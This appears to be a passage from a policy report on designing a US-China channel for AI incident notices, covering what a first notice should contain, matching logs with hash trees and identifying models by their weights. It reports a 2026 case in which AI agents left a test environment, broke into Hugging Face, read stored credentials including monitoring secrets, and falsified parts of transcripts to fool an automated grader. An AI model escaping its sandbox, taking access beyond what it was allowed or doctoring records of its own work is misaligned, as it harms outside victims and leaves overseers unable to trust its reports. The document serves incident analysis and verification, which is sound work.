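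The company is also a poor judge of its own case at this stage. It has the fullest records, but also the strongest motive to find an innocent explanation quickly. Deadlines can make this worse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that reports will be premature and unreliable if the deadline assumes the causes have already been analyzed. The forum is an association of large AI developers, who would have to meet such deadlines, so it has an interest in lenient ones. Its argument still holds, but it is a reason to ask for less in the first message, not to send that message later.

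An early explanation that turns out to be wrong does lasting damage to the sender's credibility. Suppose a government says at 07:00 that a test caused the incident, then says at noon that hijackers did. An honest government that spoke too soon would send those two messages, but so would a guilty one whose first story was no longer believable. The receiver will reasonably think guilt more likely, and it will also discount the addresses and times the sender reported, even though they were correct.

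The sender can include a tentative explanation if it labels it as tentative, as the nuclear convention's phrase "assumed or established cause" allows. A sender could write, "We think, with low confidence, that a test environment failed. A stolen password could also explain the incident." This may help the receiver, which could search for signs of the stolen password.

Officials must preserve this separation as they pass the notice up the hierarchy. OpenAI's email described a server that ran an outside agent's instructions and stored a file for it. Two weeks later Marles told reporters that the system had "not been in any way compromised". He probably meant that the agent had done no lasting damage, but a security engineer would call that server compromised. Officials who brief a head of government during a crisis should attach the original wording to their summary.

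### What the existing proposals ask for

The fullest public design for a US-China channel comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, came out after President Trump's 2026 visit to Beijing and before the September agreement. It provisionally recommends a bilateral, voluntary channel limited to technical facts about incidents. A three-tier framework would govern when and how the two sides use the channel, drawing on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between sharing information routinely, reporting an incident and responding to one. The channel would not handle attribution (who was responsible) or the exchange of intelligence.

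They also prefer civilian hosts, because military links are especially likely to stop working when relations worsen. For the United States, they suggest the State Department, which already runs the centre that handles missile notices, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with leading AI developers. The Chinese foreign ministry would be the natural counterpart, working with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and has the technical staff that the ministry lacks. The Cyberspace Administration could also lead, so that notices would reach technical experts sooner.

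A second IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, calls for regular meetings to agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The reviews would provide a later occasion to address cause and blame, which a first notice should not try to settle.

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* is more specific about which incidents to report and what to include. Governments would report an incident that killed or seriously harmed more than one person, caused losses above $200,000, or seriously breached or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. Within 48 hours of the incident, they would send a short summary with a model card, the nature of the failure, whether the incident is contained, its impact and the follow-up measures. A model card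 is a developer's description of a model, typically covering its intended uses, test results and known limits.

Any notice should include containment status and impact, but the first one should leave out the model card. If the model is on public sale, the receiver can already read the card. If it is an internal research model like the one in the Medicare case, a rival could learn from the card how advanced the developer's unreleased work is. Neither card would help the grid operator that morning. The 48-hour limit is too long for an attack that ends in under four hours. It also runs from the incident, so OpenAI's deadline would have passed weeks before anyone there knew of the breach. A better rule would start the clock at discovery, require the first notice within hours, and keep the 48-hour limit for the fuller summary.

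Karson and Koh suggest building a shared template from existing work, including the Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. The framework has 29 criteria and is meant to make reports from different countries comparable. Its definitions could save negotiators months of argument, but it is too long for a duty officer to complete during an attack.

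The Medicare breach is a useful test of what each proposal would cover. Karson and Koh would exclude it, because they define an incident as one that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. It would probably also fall below the thresholds in the 48-hour proposal, since nobody was hurt and a statistics portal is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure. Gomez and Machado would include it if the agent's conduct counted as loss of control or as a near miss that exposed a risk to other countries. Their approach seems better for the first years of a channel, because small incidents give both sides practice and an unexplained intrusion can look hostile long before anyone has added up the losses.

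### Whether to leave out blame and intent

Karson and Koh's ban on attribution conflicts with the receiver's main interest, which is the other side's intent. The grid operator's government is deciding whether to strike back, and intent matters more to that decision than any list of addresses. A notice that omits intent may look evasive.

Experience with accident reporting supports the ban. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined nine American industries, including aviation and nuclear power. They found that reporting systems rarely combine learning from accidents with punishing those responsible, because the two goals require opposite designs. A company that expects a fine will not volunteer a report. Fear of sanctions or a public accusation could likewise keep rival states from reporting.

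That parallel is limited, because a rival government suspects a deliberate act, which an aviation regulator seldom does after a crash. The stronger argument for leaving intent out of a first notice is that a statement about it would achieve very little. The receiver cannot check it, and in the earlier example a bare denial raised belief in an accident only from 20% to 23%. It would also delay the addresses, because lawyers and senior politicians will want to approve any sentence about responsibility before the notice goes out.

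Even with the ban, the two sides may not know whether an incident qualifies for the channel. Karson and Koh reserve it for shared risks, such as malfunctions and criminal misuse, and would send clearly adversarial acts by a state to other forums. At seven in the morning, nobody may know which of these the grid attack was. If the channel is only for incidents that are not hostile state acts, a government that opens it is in effect claiming innocence, and a guilty government will do the same. The two sides would do better to agree that the channel is open for any serious AI incident of unknown cause, and that using it is not an admission or denial of fault.

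It is probably best to send two messages by separate routes. The technical desk sends the notice at once, without blame or denial. Any statement about intent comes a few hours later from a political leader, whose public word carries more weight than a line on a form. The notice can name the company or, if the government does not want to reveal the name yet, carry a commitment to it.

Narrow notices may also be better able to outlast a political quarrel. In 2023, the United States announced that from 1 June it would stop giving Russia data on the status and location of US missiles. A Russian deputy foreign minister then said that Moscow would continue the launch notices under the 1988 agreement and that Washington intended to do the same, China Daily reported.

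### A correct notice that went astray

On 25 January 1995 a team of Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, on Norway's northern coast, to study the northern lights. Russia's early-warning system identified it as a possible missile. The rocket climbed to 1,453 kilometres, and its path crossed the corridor that American missiles from North Dakota would take to Moscow, according to a history by the US military's European Command.

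Norway had given notice on 21 December, when its foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo and asked them to inform their governments. The letter gave a launch period from 15 January to 10 February, the daily launch hours, the type of rocket and the predicted impact area of each stage. It ended by saying that no reply was necessary.

According to the usual account, which Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) quotes from a reference book, nobody passed the letter to the Russian radar operators. The letter may instead have reached the right office, where an official filed it as routine. Norway had launched more than 600 rockets from the range by then, and it did not point out in the letter that this one was much bigger than the others.

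Observers still disagree about how dangerous the alarm was. A former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, rated the danger three out of ten in an interview with Russia Matters. He doubts that the alarm reached President Yeltsin that day, and finds it plausible that officials staged the famous scene with the nuclear briefcase the day after. Even on his account, radar operators had to work out for themselves something their government had known for a month.

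The two possible failures have different remedies. If the letter never reached the operators, the sender should have required a reply from the people who watch the screens, not just a receipt from an embassy. For an AI notice, the reply should come from the engineers who defend the affected network and the military officers who might otherwise report an attack. If an official read the letter and saw nothing unusual, the sender should have put the unusual fact in the first line. OpenAI's email failed in both ways. It went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and it was framed as a report of a "security vulnerability", which that inbox routinely received. The unusual fact was that an AI agent had already used the vulnerability to break in.

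## Incident logs and the traces of an attack

The receiver of even a careful first notice has to take a lot on trust. Logs can reduce how much, because an attack leaves records at both ends of the connection and the sender normally cannot see the victim's records.

The two sets of records only partly overlap. The victim never sees the fullest record, the agent's *transcript*, which lists the agent's instructions, its reasoning and each action it took.

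| Record | Held where the agent ran | Held by the victim | What sharing it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network addresses | Every address the agent contacted | Often only the last address on the route | Relay machines, some of which belong to innocent firms |
| Timestamps | When each command left | When each command arrived | Little |
| Commands | All of them, including those that failed early | Those that reached its machines | Attack methods that may still work elsewhere |
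| Credentials (passwords and access keys) | Those the agent found or stole | Which ones someone used, and on which accounts | Keys that may still open the victim's systems |
| Agent transcripts | Complete, if the company kept them | None | What the model can do, and how its developer tests it |

If the agent passed through a cloud company's machines, that company may hold another copy of some of these records. Neither government controls that copy, so it is useful for settling a disagreement between them.

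### Matching two logs

Suppose the grid operator's log shows that the intruder tried the user name "maint_2019" at 03:17:42 and requested a settings file at 04:05:09, and the operator has told nobody. If the sender produces a log that records both events at those exact times, it almost certainly has records from the machines that carried out the attack. The attack lasted three and a half hours, or 12,600 seconds. A forger who knew about both events but not their times would have one chance in 12,600 of guessing the first time and about one in 159 million of guessing both.

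Clocks drift. If the sender's clock ran four seconds fast, every timestamp in its log should be four seconds too late, so engineers should compare timestamps for hundreds of events and look for a steady gap.

The test works only while the receiver keeps its own records secret. Once the receiver tells the sender what it saw, the sender can copy those events into a false log. The sender should therefore commit to its log before the receiver says which events it wants to see. The intruder may also have copied the operator's logs while inside the network, so the best records for the test are ones the intruder could not have reached, such as those of the telephone company that carries the operator's traffic.

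A match shows where the activity came from, but not that it was unintended. As with the accurate address list, the likelihood ratio is 1, because a match is equally likely whether or not the activity was intended. A guilty government could delete a ministry's order from its records without affecting the match, because the order left no trace at the grid operator. Engineers who trust the log can still use it to find back doors they had missed, and the sender can no longer deny that its machines were involved.

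### Two halves of one incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Each company held half of the evidence, but neither knew this for a week after the intrusion ended.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and could tell that AI agents had run the attack, but it did not know which model they used. It could not even say whether this was a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or one that anybody can download. ("Proving which model was involved" discusses how a model's outputs might identify it.)

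OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in its own systems, but its staff saw no link to Hugging Face. They found the link on 20 July, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service contained access keys to Hugging Face, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the keys. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the same sequence, based on a talk by OpenAI staff at a security conference.

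The two keys were the strongest part of the match. An access key is a long random string that nobody could guess, and Hugging Face had not published the stolen ones. The server name and the shared account made a coincidence even less likely. OpenAI's staff took about a day to establish all this once they were looking, but they started looking because of later activity on their own network. A government whose company had been the victim would have known for at least four days that AI agents had attacked the company, without knowing whose agents they were.

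Rivals should not copy the exchange exactly. Hugging Face volunteered the server name and the account, which was reasonable between two companies that already worked together. A suspicious receiver would first ask the sender to list everything it had found. The receiver could also check the keys without either side revealing them. The sender would send a hash of each key, and the receiver would compare these with hashes of the keys it knew to be stolen. This is safe for long random keys, but not for short passwords, which the receiver could guess.

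Hugging Face also had records from a third party. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or one every 22 seconds on average. Investigators recovered the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base, then matched them with Hugging Face's platform logs. Neither company ran that machine, so a rival would have had less reason to suspect that OpenAI had doctored its records.

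No team could read that many entries quickly by hand. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, which look the same whether an attacker or an investigator submits them. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own machines. The work took hours instead of days, and the analysis did not send the stolen credentials outside the company. A government that expects to check a rival's logs should have such a model ready.

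Logs from honest parties may not match exactly. Hugging Face's reconstruction starts at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, while OpenAI's timeline puts the first code that the agents ran on the outside machine at 08:30. Hugging Face counted test submissions as well as commands, which may explain the six-hour gap. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* also records several corrections to Hugging Face's account, covering the length of the campaign, the description of the datasets and a mistaken statement about a third party's role. A state that receives logs should ask the sender to explain any mismatch, because treating every mismatch as a lie would lead it to reject genuine evidence. It should worry more if the explanations keep changing.

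### Fixing a log with a hash tree

The sender may want to commit to the content of 17,000 records today and show only a few of them next week. With a single hash of the whole file, the sender could prove what a record said only by handing over the whole file. A hash tree lets the sender prove the content of a few records without handing over the rest. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify one in *RFC 9162* for public logs of the certificates that identify websites, and note that the method suits any kind of data.

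With eight records, it works like this:

1. The sender joins each record to its own random number and hashes the result. This gives eight hashes, h1 to h8.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, so that h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4), and so on.
3. It does the same with those four hashes, which gives h1234 and h5678.
4. It hashes these two together to get the *root*, and sends the root to the receiver.

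```
                        root
               /                    \
           h1234                    h5678
          /     \                  /     \
       h12       h34            h56       h78
      /   \     /   \          /   \     /   \
     h1   h2   h3   h4        h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Suppose the sender later wants to reveal only record 4, a login at 03:17:42. It sends that record, its random number, and the hashes h3, h12 and h5678, which don't reveal the other seven records. The receiver computes h4 from the record and its random number, then h34 from h3 and h4, then h1234 from h12 and h34, and finally the root from h1234 and h5678. If the result matches the root it received earlier, record 4 was in the log in exactly that form, because changing even one character would have produced a different root.

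Laurie and colleagues leave out the random numbers because certificates are public. A secret log needs them because the receiver could otherwise guess a short record and test the guess against the record's hash, as with the eight company names earlier.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 16,384 records (2¹⁴) needs 14 hashes, and one of 17,000 needs 15, because 17,000 lies between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof for 17,000 records is 480 bytes. A billion records would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. If the sender also hashes the time, address and command of each event as separate records, it can prove when a command arrived without revealing the command.

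The log can keep growing while the investigation continues. The sender might send one root at 07:00 and another at 10:00, with a short proof that the later log contains the earlier one unchanged. If the log had four records at 07:00 and eight at 10:00, the proof is a single hash, h5678. The receiver combines it with the old root, h1234, and checks that the result is the new root. The log can also be built quickly. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach report more than 1,750 events a second for a similar tree. At that rate, 17,000 records would take about ten seconds.

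### What the tree cannot prove

Like any commitment, a hash tree cannot show that the log was true or complete when the sender built the tree. Crosby and Wallach state that their design protects only the events recorded before the keeper of the log became dishonest, and outsiders may not know when that was.

The receiver can use its own log to test for missing records. Suppose the sender has deleted 1% of the records that should match events in the grid operator's log. The operator picks 300 of its own events at random and asks for the matching records. The chance that none of the 300 is missing is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the operator would very probably catch the deletion. The operator should choose the events, because the sender would choose records that suit it. Sampling cannot reveal a missing order from a ministry, because the operator has no matching record of it.

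A record can also be false even when the company is honest. OpenAI let three outside investigators examine its agents' transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. The agents wrongly believed that an automated grader would read the transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. All the falsification the investigators saw was small in scale, but a hash tree built from these transcripts would have preserved the false entries along with the true ones.

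The monitoring equipment may be at risk too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its monitoring tool's sensors. A rival would certainly ask whether the agents had also altered what the sensors recorded, which reading the credentials does not prove. Records from separate network hardware that the agents had no access to would be better evidence than another file from the same servers.

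Laurie and colleagues also warn that the keeper of a log can show different versions to different people. A government could send one root to its rival and another to its own parliament, then open whichever version suited each audience. Publishing the root prevents this. The root is only 64 characters long and reveals nothing about the records.

### Forged and planted traces

A third country that wants two rivals to quarrel can attack one from rented or hijacked machines in the other, and the logs at both ends will match without any forgery. It can also leave misleading clues, such as comments in the language of the country it wants blamed or a tool that investigators associate with a particular spy service. These clues are easy to plant and should count for little. In the Hugging Face case, the agents worked from an outside machine, so an investigator who traced the attack only to the nearest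 address would have blamed the wrong party. The log also contained decoy activity, which Hugging Face had to separate from the real damage.

A real hijacking usually leaves traces at the data centre, such as a login from abroad with a stolen password. But a guilty government can add the same traces to its log the day after the attack and claim that someone hijacked its machines. To make such additions detectable, the data centre can send a new root hash of its log to an outside timekeeper every hour. Traces added the next day won't match the hashes already sent. At 32 bytes an hour, a year of hashes takes up about 280 kilobytes.

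Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose signs of hijacking turn up after 90% of real hijackings. A guilty government that can add them to its logs afterwards might produce them in 75% of deliberate attacks, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.2. If it had to plant them during the attack, it might manage this in 15% of cases. The ratio would then be 6, enough to raise the probability of the innocent explanation from 20% to 60%. Early timestamps force a government to finish its cover story before it knows what the victim will notice, though it can still prepare one in advance. If OpenAI had sent out hourly roots in July, its records for 9 to 13 July would have been fixed before Hugging Face published any details that a false account could be written to match.

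The accuser can also lie. A government looking for a pretext could invent an attack, or add a few fake commands to the record of a real one to make it look more hostile. The sender should therefore ask the accuser to commit to its log too, and the two sides can then take turns choosing which records to open.

### Would a rival have believed OpenAI?

Schneier, a security expert, thinks the same intrusion would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Washington might then have had to judge the explanation that Hugging Face received.

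On 21 July, five weeks before OpenAI published its technical report, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Delangue knew that the evidence matched and had some idea of what the agents had taken, but he also had a working relationship with OpenAI. A rival government without that relationship would have needed some other reason to believe that the breach wasn't malicious.

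Hugging Face could establish what the agents took without OpenAI's help, and what they took is some evidence of their purpose. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to the test they were taking. A spy service would probably have looked more widely. But OpenAI reports that its agents also downloaded four private code repositories and collected many credentials, which a spy service would have valued highly. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but most spies don't try to break things either. Overall, the stolen material points to an accident rather than spying, but not conclusively.

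Records from before the intrusion are better evidence. On 6 July, five days before the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems, OpenAI reported a software flaw to an outside supplier after its agents caused an outage on OpenAI's own network. The supplier could confirm the date. A government inventing a cover story would have had to damage its own company's systems in advance and involve an outsider. The report shows that the company already had trouble controlling its agents, but it does not prove that nobody ordered the later intrusion. Axios adds that staff looked into an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. The admission embarrasses OpenAI, which makes it more believable, though a suspicious reader might wonder why staff let the test run.

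The agents' instructions would have been the most valuable single record, because they would show whether anyone had named Hugging Face as a target. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt. It also contained no code, whereas Hugging Face's report included code and evidence from its systems. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) had listed the prompts and incentives among the things outsiders needed to know, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, along with how soon OpenAI detected the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents. A prompt that OpenAI had committed to before 16 July would have been strong evidence. A sceptic could still say that someone gave the real order elsewhere, but then the transcripts of hundreds of separate runs would have to show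 agents finding their way to Hugging Face without it.

The outside investigators had the access needed to check this. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August, and received about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. Two of the three visits were added to the original plan. OpenAI invited the team back for the last visit to provide a fuller set of transcripts, because the investigators had said their data was incomplete.

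A victim can reconstruct nearly every command in an attack and still misjudge its purpose. Hugging Face inferred from the traces that the agents came to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most wanted to learn how the automated marker worked so that they could fool it.

A rival would have had several objections to this investigation. OpenAI chose the investigators, set the period they could examine and could remove any non-public information from what they published, although the investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's own report. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and describe those agents as often unreliable. None of this suggests that the investigators were wrong, and they had far more access than a rival would normally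 get. But a government deciding whether to believe an adversary would want to help choose the investigators and to pick some of the transcripts itself.

It would also want the other government to be able to obtain the records, since a government cannot share logs that its companies have deleted or need not hand over. Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the incident, and that US state laws on the subject require little more than a date and a short summary.

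### What transcripts give away

Transcripts are the best evidence of purpose but also the riskiest to share, because they reveal which attacks a model can carry out, how long it persists and how it recovers from failures. A competitor could also train its own model on the reasoning, a serious concern when the US government already accuses Chinese firms of copying American models from their output. The outside investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than a hundred excerpts of raw reasoning, but the company allowed them to publish only thirty and had some figures removed to protect its intellectual property.

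The transcripts also contain the victim's secrets. The records of a successful break-in show how to repeat it and often include working keys. Once the sender's government collects them to prepare its message, it has a guide to the grid operator's network, even if nobody ordered the attack. The operator should replace every key the intruder could have seen, even if the sender promises to delete its copies. If the agent also broke into firms in other countries, the sender should leave the records of those break-ins out of any file it gives to a rival.

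The hash tree lets the sender reveal the time and target of an event while withholding the reasoning behind it. It still leaks a little information, because the number of hashes in a proof hints at the scale of the operation. A proof of 15 hashes, for example, means the log has between about 16,000 and 33,000 records. The sender can hide this by filling the log to a fixed size with dummy records before building the tree. To check the reasoning itself, an inspector could read selected transcripts on the sender's premises and take away only answers to agreed questions, such as "Did any instruction name the grid operator?"

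### The 2013 arrangement between the United States and Russia

Rival governments have already agreed to exchange technical evidence of cyberattacks. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes the arrangement the two countries reached in June 2013. Their computer emergency teams would regularly share technical signs of malicious software that seemed to come from the other country's territory. For serious incidents, either government could send a formal inquiry through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which were already staffed around the clock. A voice line connected the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official in Moscow.

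The United States used the link between the centres on 31 October 2016, eight days before the presidential election, to complain about hacking that targeted election systems. CyberScoop reports that an American official called the reply "noncommittal". According to Lawfare, another said that the choice of channel was part of the message. The Senate Intelligence Committee later counted eight messages, four from each side, only three of them substantive. The United States supplied technical data. Russia denied any connection and said that some of the same activity had hit it too.

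Russian officials describe the exchange differently. According to The Moscow Times (2017), Oleg Khramov, a Russian security official, said the first American message was vague and repeated media reports. He said that a later message contained network addresses, and that Russia gave "exhaustive answers, including a technical plan", which Washington never followed up. According to TASS, another official, Nikolai Murashov, complained in 2019 that the State Department had refused to let Russia publish the correspondence, citing its confidentiality.

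American intelligence agencies had concluded that the Russian government directed the hacking, and if they were right, no procedure would have produced an honest answer. Still, the arrangement had a gap that a US-China channel could avoid. The accuser could send addresses, which would show a guilty party which of its machines the victim had found, but the public description includes no duty to preserve logs and no way to test the reply. Under a matching procedure, Russia would have committed to its records for those addresses before seeing the American details, and the United States would then have chosen which entries to open. A refusal would also have been informative, at least once Russian engineers had had enough time to find the records.

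A simpler remedy for the quarrel over publication is for both governments to sign every message and agree at the start which parts either may release. If one later misquotes the exchange, the other can prove it.

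## Proving which model was involved

Matching logs can tie the attack on the grid operator to a data centre, but they seldom identify the model that ran there. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 log entries and still could not name the model behind its break-in. Governments may need to identify a model in three situations, each of which bears on a different decision:

- Investigators find weights on a seized server and ask whether they are a stolen copy of a particular company's model. If so, other copies may exist, and other governments need to know what to look for.
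- A victim has text or commands from an attack and asks whether a particular model produced them. The answer tells it which company to call and what else the attacker might be able to do.
- The sender promises that the company has gone back to an older and safer model, and the receiver asks whether that is the model now running. It may want to know before it unblocks the company's machines.

Identifying the model does not show who ordered its use. If its weights are public, anyone could have run it, including a third country that wants the developer's government to take the blame. But a match with an unreleased model narrows the suspects to the developer, its government and anyone who could have stolen the weights.

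### A hash of the weights

The simplest identifier is a hash of the model's weight file. If police in a third country seize a server and find a file whose hash matches one a company had already registered, the file is that company's model. A false match is practically impossible, and a rival can't learn how the model works from the hash.

A mismatch means very little, because almost any change to the weights produces a new hash. *Fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually alters most of the weights, and *quantisation* rounds them so that the model needs less memory. Some fine-tuning stores its changes in a small separate file, so the hash of the original weights still matches. But a thief can easily break the match without changing the model's answers, by reordering its internal units and rearranging the connections to fit.

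A hash also cannot show by itself which model is running, because a sender that has swapped models can still send the old hash from the register. So someone or something the receiver trusts has to compute the hash on the machine. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using a protected area of a chip to establish that the code and weights in a test are the same as those in use. They warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think states could eventually solve the wider problem of confirming that models and their outputs were generated as claimed, but many of the devices needed do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

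### Comparing the weights themselves

Investigators who have both models can compare their weights for signs of a common origin, which remain even after the file is changed. Training starts from random numbers, so two developers who start separately end up with unrelated weights, even if they use the same data. A fine-tuned copy's weights normally stay close to the original's.

The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 when two long lists are unrelated. A tiny model might have the weights (3, −1, 2). Fine-tuning might move them to (3.1, −0.9, 2.0), which has a similarity of 0.999 to the original. A separately trained model with the weights (−1, 2, 2.5) has a similarity of 0. But if a thief only reorders the original weights to (2, 3, −1), the similarity falls to 0.07, so a direct comparison would not reveal the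 theft. Better tests search for a reordering that lines the two models up before comparing them, or measure something that reordering does not affect.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, take the second approach. They feed 200 short texts into a model and measure how each of its layers, the successive stages of its calculation, changes the model's internal state. For each text and layer they record three numbers: the relative size of the change, how that size differs from the previous layer's, and how far the state has moved from its starting point. A model with 32 layers gives 32 × 200 × 3 = 19,200 numbers, which fit in less than a tenth of a megabyte. They then compare the numbers from two models.

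Results for versions of Llama-2-7B, an open model, show why the choice of test matters. Training data is counted in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Pair of models | Similarity of the weights | Similarity of the layer-by-layer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original and a copy trained on 5 million more tokens | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Original and a copy trained on 700 billion more tokens | 0.51 | 1.000 |
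| Original and a copy cut down to 1.3 billion weights | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Average unrelated pair, from the study's main test | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The cut-down copy appears unrelated to the original when their weights are compared directly. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) finds a similar limit in the Qwen2.5 family. Ordinary fine-tuning left the weights close to those of the base model, but long further training on code or mathematics moved them well away.

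In their main test, Tang and colleagues compared 56 models from seven families. With a cut-off of 0.5, their method recognised all 98 related pairs and wrongly matched none of the 672 unrelated ones. That is a good result, but they were testing their own method, the largest models had about 14 billion weights, and the method could perform differently on a new family. The pairs were also not independent, and even if they had been, zero errors in 672 would be compatible with a true false-match rate of about 0.4%.

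Some older tests did much worse. REEF, which compares models' internal states, scored every unrelated pair above 0.5, so a government using that cut-off would have wrongly concluded that every pair involved copying. Models trained on similar text represent it in similar ways, whoever built them. *AttnDiff* (2026), which compares models' attention patterns on pairs of conflicting prompts, wrongly matched about 71% of unrelated pairs. It might have done better with a higher cut-off, since related pairs averaged 0.99 and unrelated pairs 0.75. Two governments should therefore agree on the test and its cut-off before they have a suspect.

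In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) search for the rearrangement that best lines up two models' tables of word weights, then calculate how likely a fit that good would be by chance. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off. On a public benchmark, their method classified every pair of models correctly, while four earlier methods scored between 81% and 99.6%. They acknowledge that some combinations of disguises might still escape it. Because the method examines one pair of tables at a time, a developer could perhaps let inspectors compare the word tables and keep the rest of the model private.

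Weight tests can detect that a model was built from another model's weights, but not that it was trained on another model's answers, a method called *distillation*. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, distilled its R1 model into a Qwen model by training the Qwen model on R1's output. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.98 between the distilled model and a Qwen model, against a maximum of 0.23 for unrelated pairs. The test correctly links the model to Qwen but doesn't reveal R1's part. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) also compares the distilled model with its Qwen base and not with R1. If an American company found a Chinese model that behaved like its own, a weight test could help show whether someone had stolen the weights, but it could not settle whether someone had trained the Chinese model on the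 American model's answers.

*TokenPrint* (2026) examines the words that models tend to choose, which reveals some imitation. Distillation moved a Llama-based model measurably towards its teacher, although the two shared no weights. But the test identifies the base model with less certainty. For five models distilled from R1, it ranked the true base first only once, though always in the top two.

### Running a weight test between rivals

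A company will not send an unreleased model to a rival government for comparison with a suspect copy, but the method that Tang and colleagues propose may make that unnecessary. The company computes the small file of numbers in peacetime and sends a commitment to that file and to the 200 texts. If another country later finds a suspect copy, the company opens the commitment by revealing the file and the texts. The finder then runs the texts through the copy and compares the results with the file. The finder does not have to share the suspect weights or see the company's own. A match shows that the company had this model, or a close relative, by the date of the commitment.

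The texts must stay secret until then. In the study, attackers who knew the method but not the texts could not push the similarity below 0.5, but they drove it close to −1 on texts they knew. Each set of texts is safe to use only once, so a company should commit to several.

States could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that two models match. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes one that would keep the weights private. It uses the internal pattern a model forms when it refuses a harmful request. The pattern survived fine-tuning and model merging, but it was vulnerable to changes that break a model's safety training. This weakness is serious here because someone who steals a model to attack a power grid would probably start by removing its refusals.

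### Identifying a model by its answers

If investigators can send questions to a suspect model but cannot obtain its weights, they can ask it and the model it may match the same unusual questions and compare the answers. In a 2024 case that Zhang and Goldstein describe, the task was to identify the modern characters that match rare ancient Chinese inscriptions. The test helped expose a model called Llama3-V as an uncredited copy of a Chinese model, and Llama3-V's developers withdrew it.

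Common questions are much less useful for identifying a model. Zhang and Goldstein warn that unrelated models can give nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts. *Stemma* (2026) notes that one model's answers can also shift with its instructions, settings or further training. Even a test run honestly may therefore fail to recognise the right model, or match the wrong one.

The grid operator's more basic difficulty is that it cannot question an intruding agent directly. It could leave a test question in a file that the agent is likely to read, but the agent might ignore it. Usually the victim has only what the agent wrote or typed. Short commands look much the same whichever model issued them, which is partly why Hugging Face could not tell which model was involved.

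The sender's government can do more with the same fragments by asking each of its eight companies to measure the probability that its own models assign to the recovered text. A model normally assigns a higher probability to text that it generated. No company would have to share its weights, and the government could use the results to decide where to search first. The results would not convince a rival, since the companies would be reporting on themselves.

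### Secret questions with planted answers

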